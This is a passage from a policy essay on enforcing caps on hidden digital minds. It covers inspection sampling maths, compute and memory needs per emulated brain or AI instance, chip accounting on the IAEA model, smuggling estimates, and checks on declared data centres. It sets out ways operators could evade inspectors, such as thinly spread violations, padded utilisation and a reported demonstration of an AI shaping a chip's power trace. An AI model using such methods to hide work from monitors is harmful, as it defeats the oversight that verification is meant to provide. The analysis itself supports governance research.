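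Inspectors have more time to detect minds that threaten wages or public budgets. A hidden population large enough to matter needs thousands of chips, and an operator who does not have them must buy, ship and install them. Acquiring the hardware then determines how much time inspectors have, as converting uranium does for nuclear weapons, and inspectors who notice that chips are missing may still be in time. But they would have to base their deadline on the worst case, as the IAEA does, because the operator of a large declared data centre already has the chips and could switch them to unlicensed minds within hours.

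Verification plans for AI training also have more time, because training a large model takes weeks or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, aims for a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. That is a reasonable goal if the danger lies in what people later do with the finished model. But the crime against a captive mind happens during the run, so detection after the run ends is too late to stop it.

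### With what confidence

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they check a random sample. Imagine a country with a large number of racks, the cabinets that hold servers in a data centre, of which r are running unlicensed minds. Inspectors examine a randomly chosen fraction f of all racks. Any particular offending rack escapes with probability 1 − f. If r is small compared with the total, the racks escape nearly independently of one another, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − f)^r. The inspectors find at least one with probability

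P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^r

Inspectors can find the share they must inspect for a chosen P by rearranging the formula: f = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/r). The IAEA uses the same rule to decide how many containers to measure. The formula slightly overstates the share needed, because inspectors never pick the same rack twice.

| Offending racks | Share to inspect for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
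| 1 | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 7% | 21% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3% |

The number of racks inspectors must examine depends on the significant quantity chosen. If a rack holds 32 H100s, the 10,000 hidden minds in the wages example would fill about 310 racks, and inspectors who examined 1% of the country's racks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those 310. To have a 95% chance of finding a single captive mind on one rack, they would have to examine 95% of the country's racks.

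The formula also shows why Cochran's complaint matters. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing, inspectors must measure about 250 containers. If 1 kg is enough for a bomb, those 250 measurements give them only a 25% chance of noticing that a bomb's worth is missing.

Shavit applies this reasoning to AI chips. He calculates that about ten H100s could train a model on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in a year. To meet Shavit's detection goal for a violation of that size, inspectors would need to sample 243 chips a year from an owner with 1,000, and about 24,300 from an owner with 100,000. To detect a training run that would occupy around 400,000 chips for a year, they would need only 58 samples out of ten million. He estimates that an inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. Checking ten million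 chips for a ten-chip violation would therefore take up to about 2,400 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

These calculations assume that an inspector who examines an offending rack recognises it. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of identifying it, and the detection probability combines the two. If inspectors recognise hidden work only half the time, they must examine 52% of racks instead of 26% to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten offending racks. If there is only one offending rack, their chance of catching it in a single round cannot exceed 50%, even if they examine every rack in the country.

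A violator who spreads a breach thinly makes inspectors more likely to sample an affected item but less likely to recognize it. If a state takes 100 grams from each of 80 containers instead of emptying eight, inspectors need to pick only about 29 of the 1,000 containers to have a 90% chance of including one with missing material, but they must then measure precisely enough to notice that a tenth is gone. Hidden minds that each use a small share of a busy rack pose the same difficulty.

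Repeated inspection rounds help much more if the violation stays in place than if the evidence disappears. Ten independent rounds that each cover 26% of racks give a 95% chance of finding a single offending rack that stays in place, though the last round may come many months after the first. But if a mind runs for only six hours, one random spot check in a 30-day month has less than a 1% chance of catching it running. Under Shavit's plan, each chip saves a record of its memory at random moments, on average once in ten days, so that inspectors can find traces of finished work.

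False alarms set another limit. If a country has 100,000 racks, inspectors looking for one captive mind must examine 95,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. With a false alarm rate of 1%, they would raise about 950 false alarms, each leading to a closer search of somebody's private data. Inspectors looking for 310 racks of captive minds would need to examine only 1,000 for the same chance of finding at least one, and would raise about ten false alarms.

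A low detection probability may still be worth having. Four independent checks a year, each with a 20% chance of detection, give a 59% chance of at least one detection, and a company that hides minds for profit has a lot to lose if caught. Nobody can say how much this deters, and the IAEA calls deterrence essentially non-quantifiable.

Sampling also works only on racks that the inspectors know about. For an undeclared building, f and P are both zero unless inspectors can sample from a wider list, such as a register of every chip manufactured. Baker and colleagues point out that someone who wants to avoid detection will pick the part of the system with the lowest detection probability, so that figure is roughly the probability for the whole system. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing hidden work in declared halls and a 20% chance of finding an undeclared site, their overall chance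 of detecting a violation is about 20%. Baker and colleagues also note an exception, which is that a violator can split a breach into small pieces and use several routes at once. A threshold of 10,000 minds would then have to apply to the total hidden in declared halls, undeclared sites and scattered devices, and the teams searching each would need smaller thresholds.

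## How much hardware one mind needs, and how fast that shrinks

Every conversion from minds to megawatts so far has used Hanson's figure of about one H100-equivalent per mind. Serious estimates range from a hundredth of that to ten million times as much, so an inspector who doesn't know which is right can't tell whether a 10-megawatt site could run a million minds or less than one.

### Counting the brain's parts

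The most common way to estimate how much computing power one mind needs is to multiply the number of parts in the brain, the operations needed to update one part, and the updates each part needs per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did this in a 2008 roadmap for emulating whole brains. They repeated the calculation for several levels of biological detail, because nobody knew how much detail a program must copy to behave as the person would. Nobody knows this today either, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

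At a coarse level, Sandberg and Bostrom treated the brain as 10^8 groups of neurons joined by 10^13 connections. One operation per connection, a hundred times a second, comes to 10^15 operations a second. A finer simulation tracks 10^11 single neurons, which send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes through 10^15 junctions called synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that this takes 10^18 operations a second, although the factors in their table multiply to 10^19. If the currents inside each neuron matter too, the simulation must divide the neuron's branches into short compartments and solve equations for each one, which takes 10^22. Simulating the cell's proteins in the finest detail they thought worthwhile takes 10^30.

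In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked the easier question of how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not the program worked as a brain does. His main method also counts synapses, but includes operations only when a synapse receives a spike. He took 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, assumed that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He checked this range against artificial systems that imitate parts of the visual system, and against an upper limit derived from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically required to erase information.

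Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

Much of the gap between Carlsmith's figure and the roadmap's 10^18 comes from how often synapses are updated. Sandberg and Bostrom updated every synapse a thousand times a second, even when no spike arrived. Event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, though the reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and more detailed neuron models are hard to adapt to this method.

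Zanichelli and colleagues worked through two models. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires when they pass a threshold. The fuller one gives each neuron five compartments and lets synapses weaken with use and recover. They expect that running a human brain in the fuller model would take a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus when it had 100,000 H100s, or roughly 100 megawatts for one mind. Both models leave out the long-term changes in synapses on which memory depends, so a mind emulated with either one could not form lasting new memories.

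Researchers have already run simulations of about this size. Zanichelli and colleagues cite one from 2024 that used 14,000 graphics chips, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. These runs test how much arithmetic the hardware can do, but they don't reproduce any person, because nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole human brain.

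### What an AI model uses

An AI system that might count as a mind would need far less computing power than an emulated brain. The leading companies keep the size of their models secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training and together called the weights. It uses about 37 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word), at roughly two operations per parameter. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk, needs about 4 × 10^12 operations a second. A single H100 would be fast enough to run about 250 such instances, though nobody has shown that any of them would be a mind.

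In practice, a single H100 can't run even one instance. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, and the chip has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the operator needs nine chips to run one.

A second instance needs much less hardware than the first. The weights stay the same while the model runs, so many instances can share one set, and each needs only its own record of the conversation so far. For V3, that record takes about 7 gigabytes per 100,000 tokens. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and about 85 conversations of that length. Power per instance falls from 9 kilowatts when one is running to about 0.2 kilowatts when 85 are, and even then the instances use only about 2% of the chips' calculating speed.

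Emulated brains could share much less. The roadmap allows eight bytes per synapse, four to record which neurons it connects and four to hold its changing state. Copies of one person could at best share the wiring, so sharing would save less than half the memory. An AI system that kept learning by changing its own weights would also lose most of the advantage of sharing, and the ability to learn is one of the traits Shiller would use to recognise a digital mind.

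### Why memory runs out before speed

An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Language models suit the chip because it can read a parameter once and use it for many conversations. But a simulated synapse needs perhaps ten operations on eight bytes, so the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

Memory requirements undermine the figure of one H100 per mind. If 10^14 spikes reach synapses every second and each takes ten operations, the computer must do 10^15 operations a second, which one H100 can do. But it must also read 800 terabytes a second from memory, which would take about 240 H100s. Storing the 125 terabytes that Hanson assumed would take about 1,600.

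In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, and one second of activity took fifty days to run. Carlsmith notes that storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so his program regenerated the connections at every step. This method works for a random network, but a simulation of a particular person would have to store that person's synapses.

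The number of synapses is uncertain. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) gives the human cortex about 10^10 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. At eight bytes per synapse, the cortex would need 80 to 800 terabytes, compared with the roadmap's estimate of 8,000 terabytes for the whole brain.

Engineers can also build chips better suited to the task than an H100. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) points to several designs that place memory right beside the arithmetic units, as brains do. Slower, cheaper memory might also be enough for synapses that are rarely active. The memory figures for H100s are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

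A file for restarting a mind has to hold everything the running mind needs, so without compression it is about as large as the mind's working memory. The brain images used to build an emulation are much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would take up between one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) and 100,000 petabytes, depending on compression.

The table converts each estimate to power at one kilowatt per H100, first for enough H100s to supply the calculating speed alone, then for enough to hold the whole mind in fast memory. An operator using only H100s would need the larger amount of power.

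| Assumption | Operations a second | Working memory | File size | Kilowatts for speed | Kilowatts for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 instance, running alone | 4 × 10^12 | 0.7 TB | 0.7 TB | 0.004 | 9 |
| V3 instance, one of 85 | 4 × 10^12 | 7 GB and a share of the weights | 7 GB and the common weights | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| Carlsmith's range | 10^13 to 10^17 | no estimate | no estimate | 0.01 to 100 | no estimate |
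| Hanson | 10^15 | 125 TB | 125 TB | 1 | 1,600 |
| Roadmap, groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 TB | 50 TB | 1 | 600 |
| Roadmap, single neurons with spikes | 10^18 | 8,000 TB | 8,000 TB | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Roadmap, currents inside neurons | 10^22 | 10,000 TB | 10,000 TB | 10,000,000 | 125,000 |

The roadmap's 8,000 terabytes would fill the memory of 100,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues reached the same cluster size by a different calculation, which suggests the arithmetic is sound, though both estimates rest on similar assumptions about what it takes to simulate a synapse.

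### How fast chips and software improve

Nvidia's V100, from 2017, does about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the kind AI work uses, on 300 watts. The H100, from 2022, does about 990 trillion on 700 watts. Performance per watt therefore rose 3.4-fold in five years, or about 1.3-fold a year. Peak speed has grown faster, about threefold every two years by the figures Zanichelli and colleagues use. Part of that growth comes from larger chips that draw more power, so a 1.6-fold yearly gain in efficiency looks like the upper end of what is plausible.

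Memory improves more slowly than calculation speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory reading speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 every two years, and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. They also report that El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, calculates about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times the memory. If memory limits a mind, the slower trend is a better guide to how fast the hardware it needs will shrink.

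Estimates of software progress vary far more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the computing required to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computing required to train language models halved about every eight months. Its range was five to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5 times a year. For running a model at a given level of performance, Epoch found in 2025 that prices were falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Competition and cheaper chips also lower prices, so these declines overstate the gains from software alone.

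*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such progress among the core difficulties of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less computing.

### Why an emulation may not get the same gains

A company that wants a cheaper language model can change almost anything about it, because customers will accept the result if it answers as well as before. Engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one, remove parameters, store the remaining ones less precisely, or train a new model on better data.

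An emulator has to preserve one particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may write just like the author, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An engineer who shrinks an emulation until it preserves only the person's conversation may end up with an imitation that needs less hardware but is no longer that person.

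Some improvements would still carry over, since better programming can speed up a fixed network without altering it. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations* reports that better algorithms have steadily sped up such simulators, and that one specialised machine runs a standard model of a small patch of cortex at 20 times biological speed. Neuroscientists might also discover that a faithful emulation can ignore most of the detail, which would abruptly reduce the computing power needed, or that it requires chemistry that current models omit, which would abruptly increase it. Either discovery could outweigh decades of better chips. At 1.6 times a year, chips take about 15 years to improve by a factor of a thousand, and the roadmap's levels often differ by more than that.

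The distinction between faithful emulations and imitations protects a cap only if the law counts faithful emulations alone as digital minds. Under a test like Shiller's, which is based on observable traits, an imitation that runs on less hardware might also need a licence, and the hardware it needs would shrink as fast as a language model's.

### Ten megawatts, now and in five years

If we ignore memory, the 10-megawatt site in the wages example held 10,000 minds at 10^15 operations a second each. If each mind needs 10^18, the same site holds ten. At 10^22, a single mind at human speed would need 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and nobody could hide that much power use.

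Under a slow trend, chips do 1.3 times as much work per watt each year and software does not improve. After five years, 10 megawatts would run about 37,000 minds at the lower requirement, or 37 at the higher one. Under a fast trend, chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year and software becomes three times as efficient, so the power needed per mind falls almost fivefold every year. After five years, 10 megawatts would run about 25 million minds at the lower requirement, or 25,000 at the higher one.

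As the hardware shrinks, so does the site that inspectors have to find. Running 10,000 minds at 10^15 operations per second each would take 2.7 megawatts after five years of slow progress, or 4 kilowatts after five years of fast progress, about as much as four small room heaters use.

The fast trend cannot continue for long, because within ten years a mind would run on less than a hundred-thousandth of the 20 watts a human brain uses. For emulated brains, the software half of the trend is doubtful from the start. If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.6 a year, 10 megawatts would run about 1,100 minds after ten years if each needs 10^18 operations a second now, and fewer if memory is the limit.

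Earlier forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The more optimistic of two trends in the 2008 roadmap projected that a million dollars would buy 10^18 operations a second by 2019. A thousand H100s, which provide that much in 16-bit arithmetic, cost tens of millions of dollars new in 2022. But language models became cheap to run much faster than most people expected.

A legislature therefore could not set its limit in megawatts and never update it. If it defined a serious violation as 10 megawatts of undeclared computing, enough for 10,000 minds at the time, then after five years on the fast trend an operator could run 2,500 times as many without exceeding the limit.

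## Counting chips from the factory to disposal

However much hardware a digital mind needs, a factory has to make it, so an inspecting body could try to track every AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard and look for any that go missing. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium this way, using a method called material accountancy.

### How the nuclear books work

The staff of a nuclear plant divide it into material balance areas. An area can be a building or part of one, as long as they can measure whatever crosses its boundary and, when necessary, everything inside. From time to time, often once a year, they measure the whole contents and compare the result with the books:

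material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and holds 597 kg at the end. It should hold 600 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, the scales may be slightly off, or the plutonium may be stuck in the pipes.

Such a gap is evidence of missing material only if it is large compared with the measurement error. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% in the material balance of an enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, and 25% at a waste store. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can object only when the gap exceeds about 130 kg. They would have a 95% chance of detecting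 a loss only if it reached about 260 kg. The agency therefore also relies on seals and cameras, and some large plants draw up their balance far more often than once a year.

Finished reactor fuel is much easier to track, because each assembly has its own number. In an area that holds only numbered items, the gap should be zero, and the agency investigates any other result.

### Chips as numbered items

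Chips can be counted individually, like nuclear fuel assemblies and unlike powder. If a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500, it should hold 11,500. If inspectors count 11,460, then 40 are missing, and the register shows which ones.

The owner may have an innocent explanation for missing chips. Chips burn out, technicians strip one machine to repair another, employees steal, and companies sell old equipment. Nuclear accounting also allows for accidental loss and theft, but owners of millions of chips would record such losses every day. Suppose that 4% of 20 million chips failed each year. Inspectors would receive 800,000 reports of dead chips, and if one in twenty were false, 40,000 working chips would be removed from the records with their paperwork in order. To catch the false reports, inspectors would need evidence for each loss rather than better instruments.

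### Fabrication and packaging

Factories print many copies of a processor on a round silicon wafer and then cut it into pieces called dies. About 60 dies the size of the H100's processor fit on one wafer, and some always have defects. Counting good dies at this stage is more like measuring powder than counting objects, because the total depends on the share of dies that are good, which the factory knows better than anyone else. If a factory made 10 million dies a year and an inspector knew that share only to within five percentage points, the inspector could not rule out that 500,000 good dies had left labeled as scrap.

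Dies have already reached a prohibited buyer at this stage. American export rules barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced processors, from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. Yet the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei's AI chip production in 2024 and 2025 depended on a stockpile of TSMC dies.

The next step, packaging, is a better place to count. A packaging company joins the die to several stacks of fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC has no rival of comparable scale in packaging leading AI chips and that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore see nearly every new chip. They could also check one company's books against another's. An H100 uses five working memory stacks, so the memory makers' sales limit how many H100s could exist, whatever the packager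 reports. Inspectors in South Africa used leftover depleted uranium in much the same way, to check how much enriched uranium the country had made.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips with today's technology, because in the worst case they could halt production at the few factories that make them. Heavy demand also makes it hard for a covert buyer to find spare production. According to IFP, an American think tank, TSMC and the main memory makers have far more orders for 2026 than they can fill, and some customers have offered double the usual price. But the shortage also makes it easy to sell finished chips that have been diverted.

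### Shipment and installation

A new chip usually goes to a company that builds servers, which may sell the servers to a distributor or a cloud provider in another country. When nuclear material changes hands, both sides report the amount. If the shipper reports 100 kg and the receiver 95 kg, someone has to explain the 5 kg difference. The IAEA tries to match every international shipment with a receipt and sends states the results twice a year.

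Trade statistics allow a crude version of this check for servers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the difference would pay for roughly 80,000 to 107,000 chips. The estimate is rough because not every server contains AI chips and national trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

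When a server arrives, inspectors must confirm that it is the one in the register. The printed serial number is not proof. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a US House committee that smugglers have copied serial numbers onto other machines before an inspection. A better check uses a secret key that the maker stores inside the chip. The inspector's computer sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the maker uses its records to identify which chip produced the signature. Nvidia already builds such keys into the H100.

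The same exchange gives a rough location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km from the computer that sent the request. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of location check on the advanced chips that American companies export. A chip that is disconnected, broken or still in its crate cannot reply, so inspectors would have to visit the chips that had stopped replying.

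Many chips would be in transit or storage at any moment. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server builder, and that weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a month old make up nearly a tenth of the total, or about 1.9 million out of 20 million H100-equivalents, and many of them are in lorries and warehouses.

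### Repair, resale and destruction

The IAEA relies on counting items only where nobody alters them. Repair workshops don't meet this condition, because technicians may build one working server out of two dead ones. Records would therefore have to track each processor rather than each server. A licensing body could treat every workshop as a separate balance area and forbid repairs elsewhere.

Resale would be simple to record if both parties reported it, but nobody is required to today. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the computing power of CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, partly by assuming that it retired about half of its 17,000 processors during 2023. That assumption is good enough for an estimate, but a register would need to show what happened to each of those roughly 8,500 processors.

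The IAEA stops tracking nuclear material in waste only after determining that certain conditions hold, for example that nobody could practicably recover the material. Inspectors could likewise keep counting a dead chip until they had checked its number and watched a machine shred it. It would be cheaper to let manufacturers replace a dead chip only if the owner returned it. That would resolve most of the 800,000 reports in the example above, but it would not cover owners who wanted no replacement.

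### The size of the gap today

Nobody keeps a register of AI chips from the factory to disposal, so the best figures come from outside researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which comes to about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch's separate estimates of about 850,000 for CoreWeave and 550,000 for Elon Musk's xAI brings the total to 15.7 million.

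Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese buyers. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, national projects, research laboratories and firms such as Tesla, but Epoch has no full breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these as well, which would leave around a million with no known owner.

Epoch estimates sales from chip makers' revenue and average prices, without checking serial numbers. It then divides the sales among customers using company statements, analysts' estimates and what the customers spend on equipment. The result shows who probably owns the chips, but not where they are, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch has located the buildings for only about 15% of them. Because the total adds up deliveries, it includes chips that have since broken. It leaves out Nvidia's unsold inventory, which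 was worth 21 billion dollars at the end of 2025.

Owners may also rent their chips to others. Epoch AI began to estimate who uses the computing power only in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five leading AI developers. Exact numbers exist mainly for national supercomputers, whose operators publish them. The company figures in the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (data up to 1 October 2026) are estimates or announcements.

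These accounts can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is as large as the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten suspect has no known owner.

### Smuggled chips as a test

American export controls offer some evidence of how well chip tracking works against people who want to evade it. The United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000,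 so more than half of the median estimate is inference.

Epoch thinks most smuggled chips passed through server builders or smaller Asian cloud companies rather than the largest customers. On the median estimate, about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "other" category are therefore in China.

Some of the cases seem to involve mismatches between the chips recorded and the chips present. In 2026 the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server builder Super Micro with shipping Nvidia servers worth at least 500 million dollars, and possibly 2.5 billion, to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it ordered from Nvidia. An inspector with access could test that claim in a few days by comparing the company's receipts with the chips on its racks. Records from the destination can also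 help. According to Tom's Hardware, permit documents for 39 planned data centres in western China listed about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, though planned purchases don't prove delivery.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to a future register, because export controls ban certain sales without listing where every chip is. Export rules also change. On 13 January 2026 the American government formally opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A register of locations could continue unchanged after such a decision, because it would record both legal and illegal transfers.

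### The covert stock in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the plan assumes that about 99% of AI-relevant computing capacity sits in large data centres that governments could declare. They add that verification equipment would raise the cost of each new data centre by perhaps 0.1% to 1%.

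In one branch of the scenario, a government cheats. At the start of 2029, its covert project holds about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of 1%. To detect that share from totals alone, inspectors would have to account for the world's chips about as accurately as the IAEA expects an enrichment plant to account for its uranium. Epoch's current figures give neither a named owner nor a country for about 17% of the world's computing capacity.

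The number of minds that could run on such a stock depends on how much memory each one needs. The table assumes 80 gigabytes of fast memory for each H100-equivalent.

| Stock (H100-equivalents) | Hanson's minds, by speed alone | Hanson's minds, if all 125 TB must fit in fast memory | Brains emulated neuron by neuron, limited by memory | AI instances like DeepSeek's V3, sharing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
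| 500,000 (covert stock in *AI 2040*) | 500,000 | about 310 | 5 | 2.7 million |
| 660,000 (median estimate smuggled to China) | 660,000 | about 410 | 6 | 3.5 million |
| 3.36 million (Epoch's "other" owners) | 3.4 million | about 2,100 | 33 | 18 million |

The scenario allows for some hidden chips because the danger it addresses is a race. According to the scenario, a covert project with so little computing power would make slow progress while the declared projects pulled ahead. Governments would also very likely detect a project of this size, and by 2040 new technology such as reliable lie detectors, which do not exist now, would make them confident that there was no such project.

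The argument about the race does little for a cap on minds, because 200 million lawful chips elsewhere would not help half a million captive minds. The same hidden chips would also run more minds as software improved. *AI 2040* tries to limit this by letting computing power grow while holding back new algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan does too little to stop researchers from publishing a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. That objection is stronger against a cap on minds, since a single mind may need far less hardware than a project to build superintelligence.

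### Chips outside the account

If chip accounting began tomorrow, about 20 million H100-equivalents would already exist. Inspectors would have to rely on owners to declare them, and check the declarations against makers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only at the start. However, the start is also when the cheater in *AI 2040* diverts its chips. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made before the accounting began would be only about 3% of the total after three years. But at a constant failure rate of 4% a year, more than half of them would still work after 15 years, though they would use far more electricity than newer chips for the same work.

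Epoch AI's estimates cover the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but omit the smaller numbers of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Three of Nvidia's best gaming cards from 2022 together calculate about as fast as one H100, and anyone can buy them in a shop.

Secret chip factories are a more distant problem. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret plant for leading AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. If digital minds later need less computing power, a smaller plant with older machines might be enough. It would still be bigger and easier to find than the computers it supplied, and inspectors could watch for it by tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips.

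## Showing that declared machines have no room for hidden work

Suppose inspectors have counted every chip in a declared data centre, and the total matches the register. The operator reports that the chips run N licensed minds, but the chips might have room for N + k. To enforce a cap, inspectors have to establish that k is zero, or at least small.

A declared machine can have spare computing speed or spare memory for hidden work. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for 85 instances of DeepSeek's V3, but an inspector who looked only at speed would conclude that they could run about 50 times as many. If the operator declares 60 instances, the free memory could hold about 25 more. Instances can also take turns, with the idle ones stored on disk, so memory limits how many run at once, while speed limits their total work in a day.

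Most of the proposed checks come from research on AI treaties, which is concerned that a state might secretly train a powerful model. Much of that research builds on Shavit's plan, in which inspectors test whether the owner's account of the work explains the memory records that chips save. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a wider set of checks, but warns that operators could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

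### The building

When a state builds a nuclear plant, the IAEA checks the plant against the drawings the state submitted, and it repeats the check over the plant's life. In this process, called design information verification, inspectors look for rooms, doors and pipes that are missing from the drawings. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, they have used laser scanners to record the pipework so they could spot later changes.

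Inspectors could check a data centre in the same way, by measuring the rooms and following the power and cooling lines. A rack of 32 H100s draws about 32 kilowatts, so a hidden row of ten racks would need about 320 kilowatts of power, and as much cooling, beyond what the drawings show. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and check whether the cooling equipment is the right size for the metered power use.

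Inspectors can most easily check a building for undeclared chips during construction, while the walls are open. They would learn whether it holds only the declared chips, but not what those chips are doing.

### Power and time budgets

Inspectors could audit computing time much as accountants audit money. They would work out how much computing the machine could have done in a month, subtract what the declared minds needed, and ask the operator to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

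Ruling out hidden work is hard mainly because no meter shows how many useful operations a chip has done. Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a program uses, ranges from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the task and how well engineers have tuned the software.

One way to check for hidden work is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work needed, assuming that the operator ran it efficiently. Suppose 10,000 chips run for a day, which makes 240,000 chip-hours, and inspectors assume a utilisation of 50%. An honest operator who reaches only 45% can explain just 216,000 chip-hours, and the missing 24,000 look like 1,000 chips doing hidden work all day. A dishonest operator who reaches 55% can declare enough work to fill the day and still have about 21,800 chip-hours left over, enough to run about 900 chips all day. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume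 the best utilisation anyone achieves in practice and offer slower operators technical help to reach it.

Inspectors can also estimate how much computing the chips do by measuring the power they draw and multiplying it by the number of operations a chip does per unit of energy. That number depends on the kind of arithmetic, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, for example, the speed of the work varied by 1 to 2% over a day. Electricity is a better guide when a program runs a finished model, as digital minds mostly do, than when it trains one, because training programs often recompute results to save memory.

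Inspectors could also compare a machine's power use over time with the pattern the declared program should produce. But operators may be able to shape the machine's power use. In a 2026 demonstration, an AI system trained a real neural network while making one chip's power use trace the rough outline of a reclining man.

### What 2% leaves open

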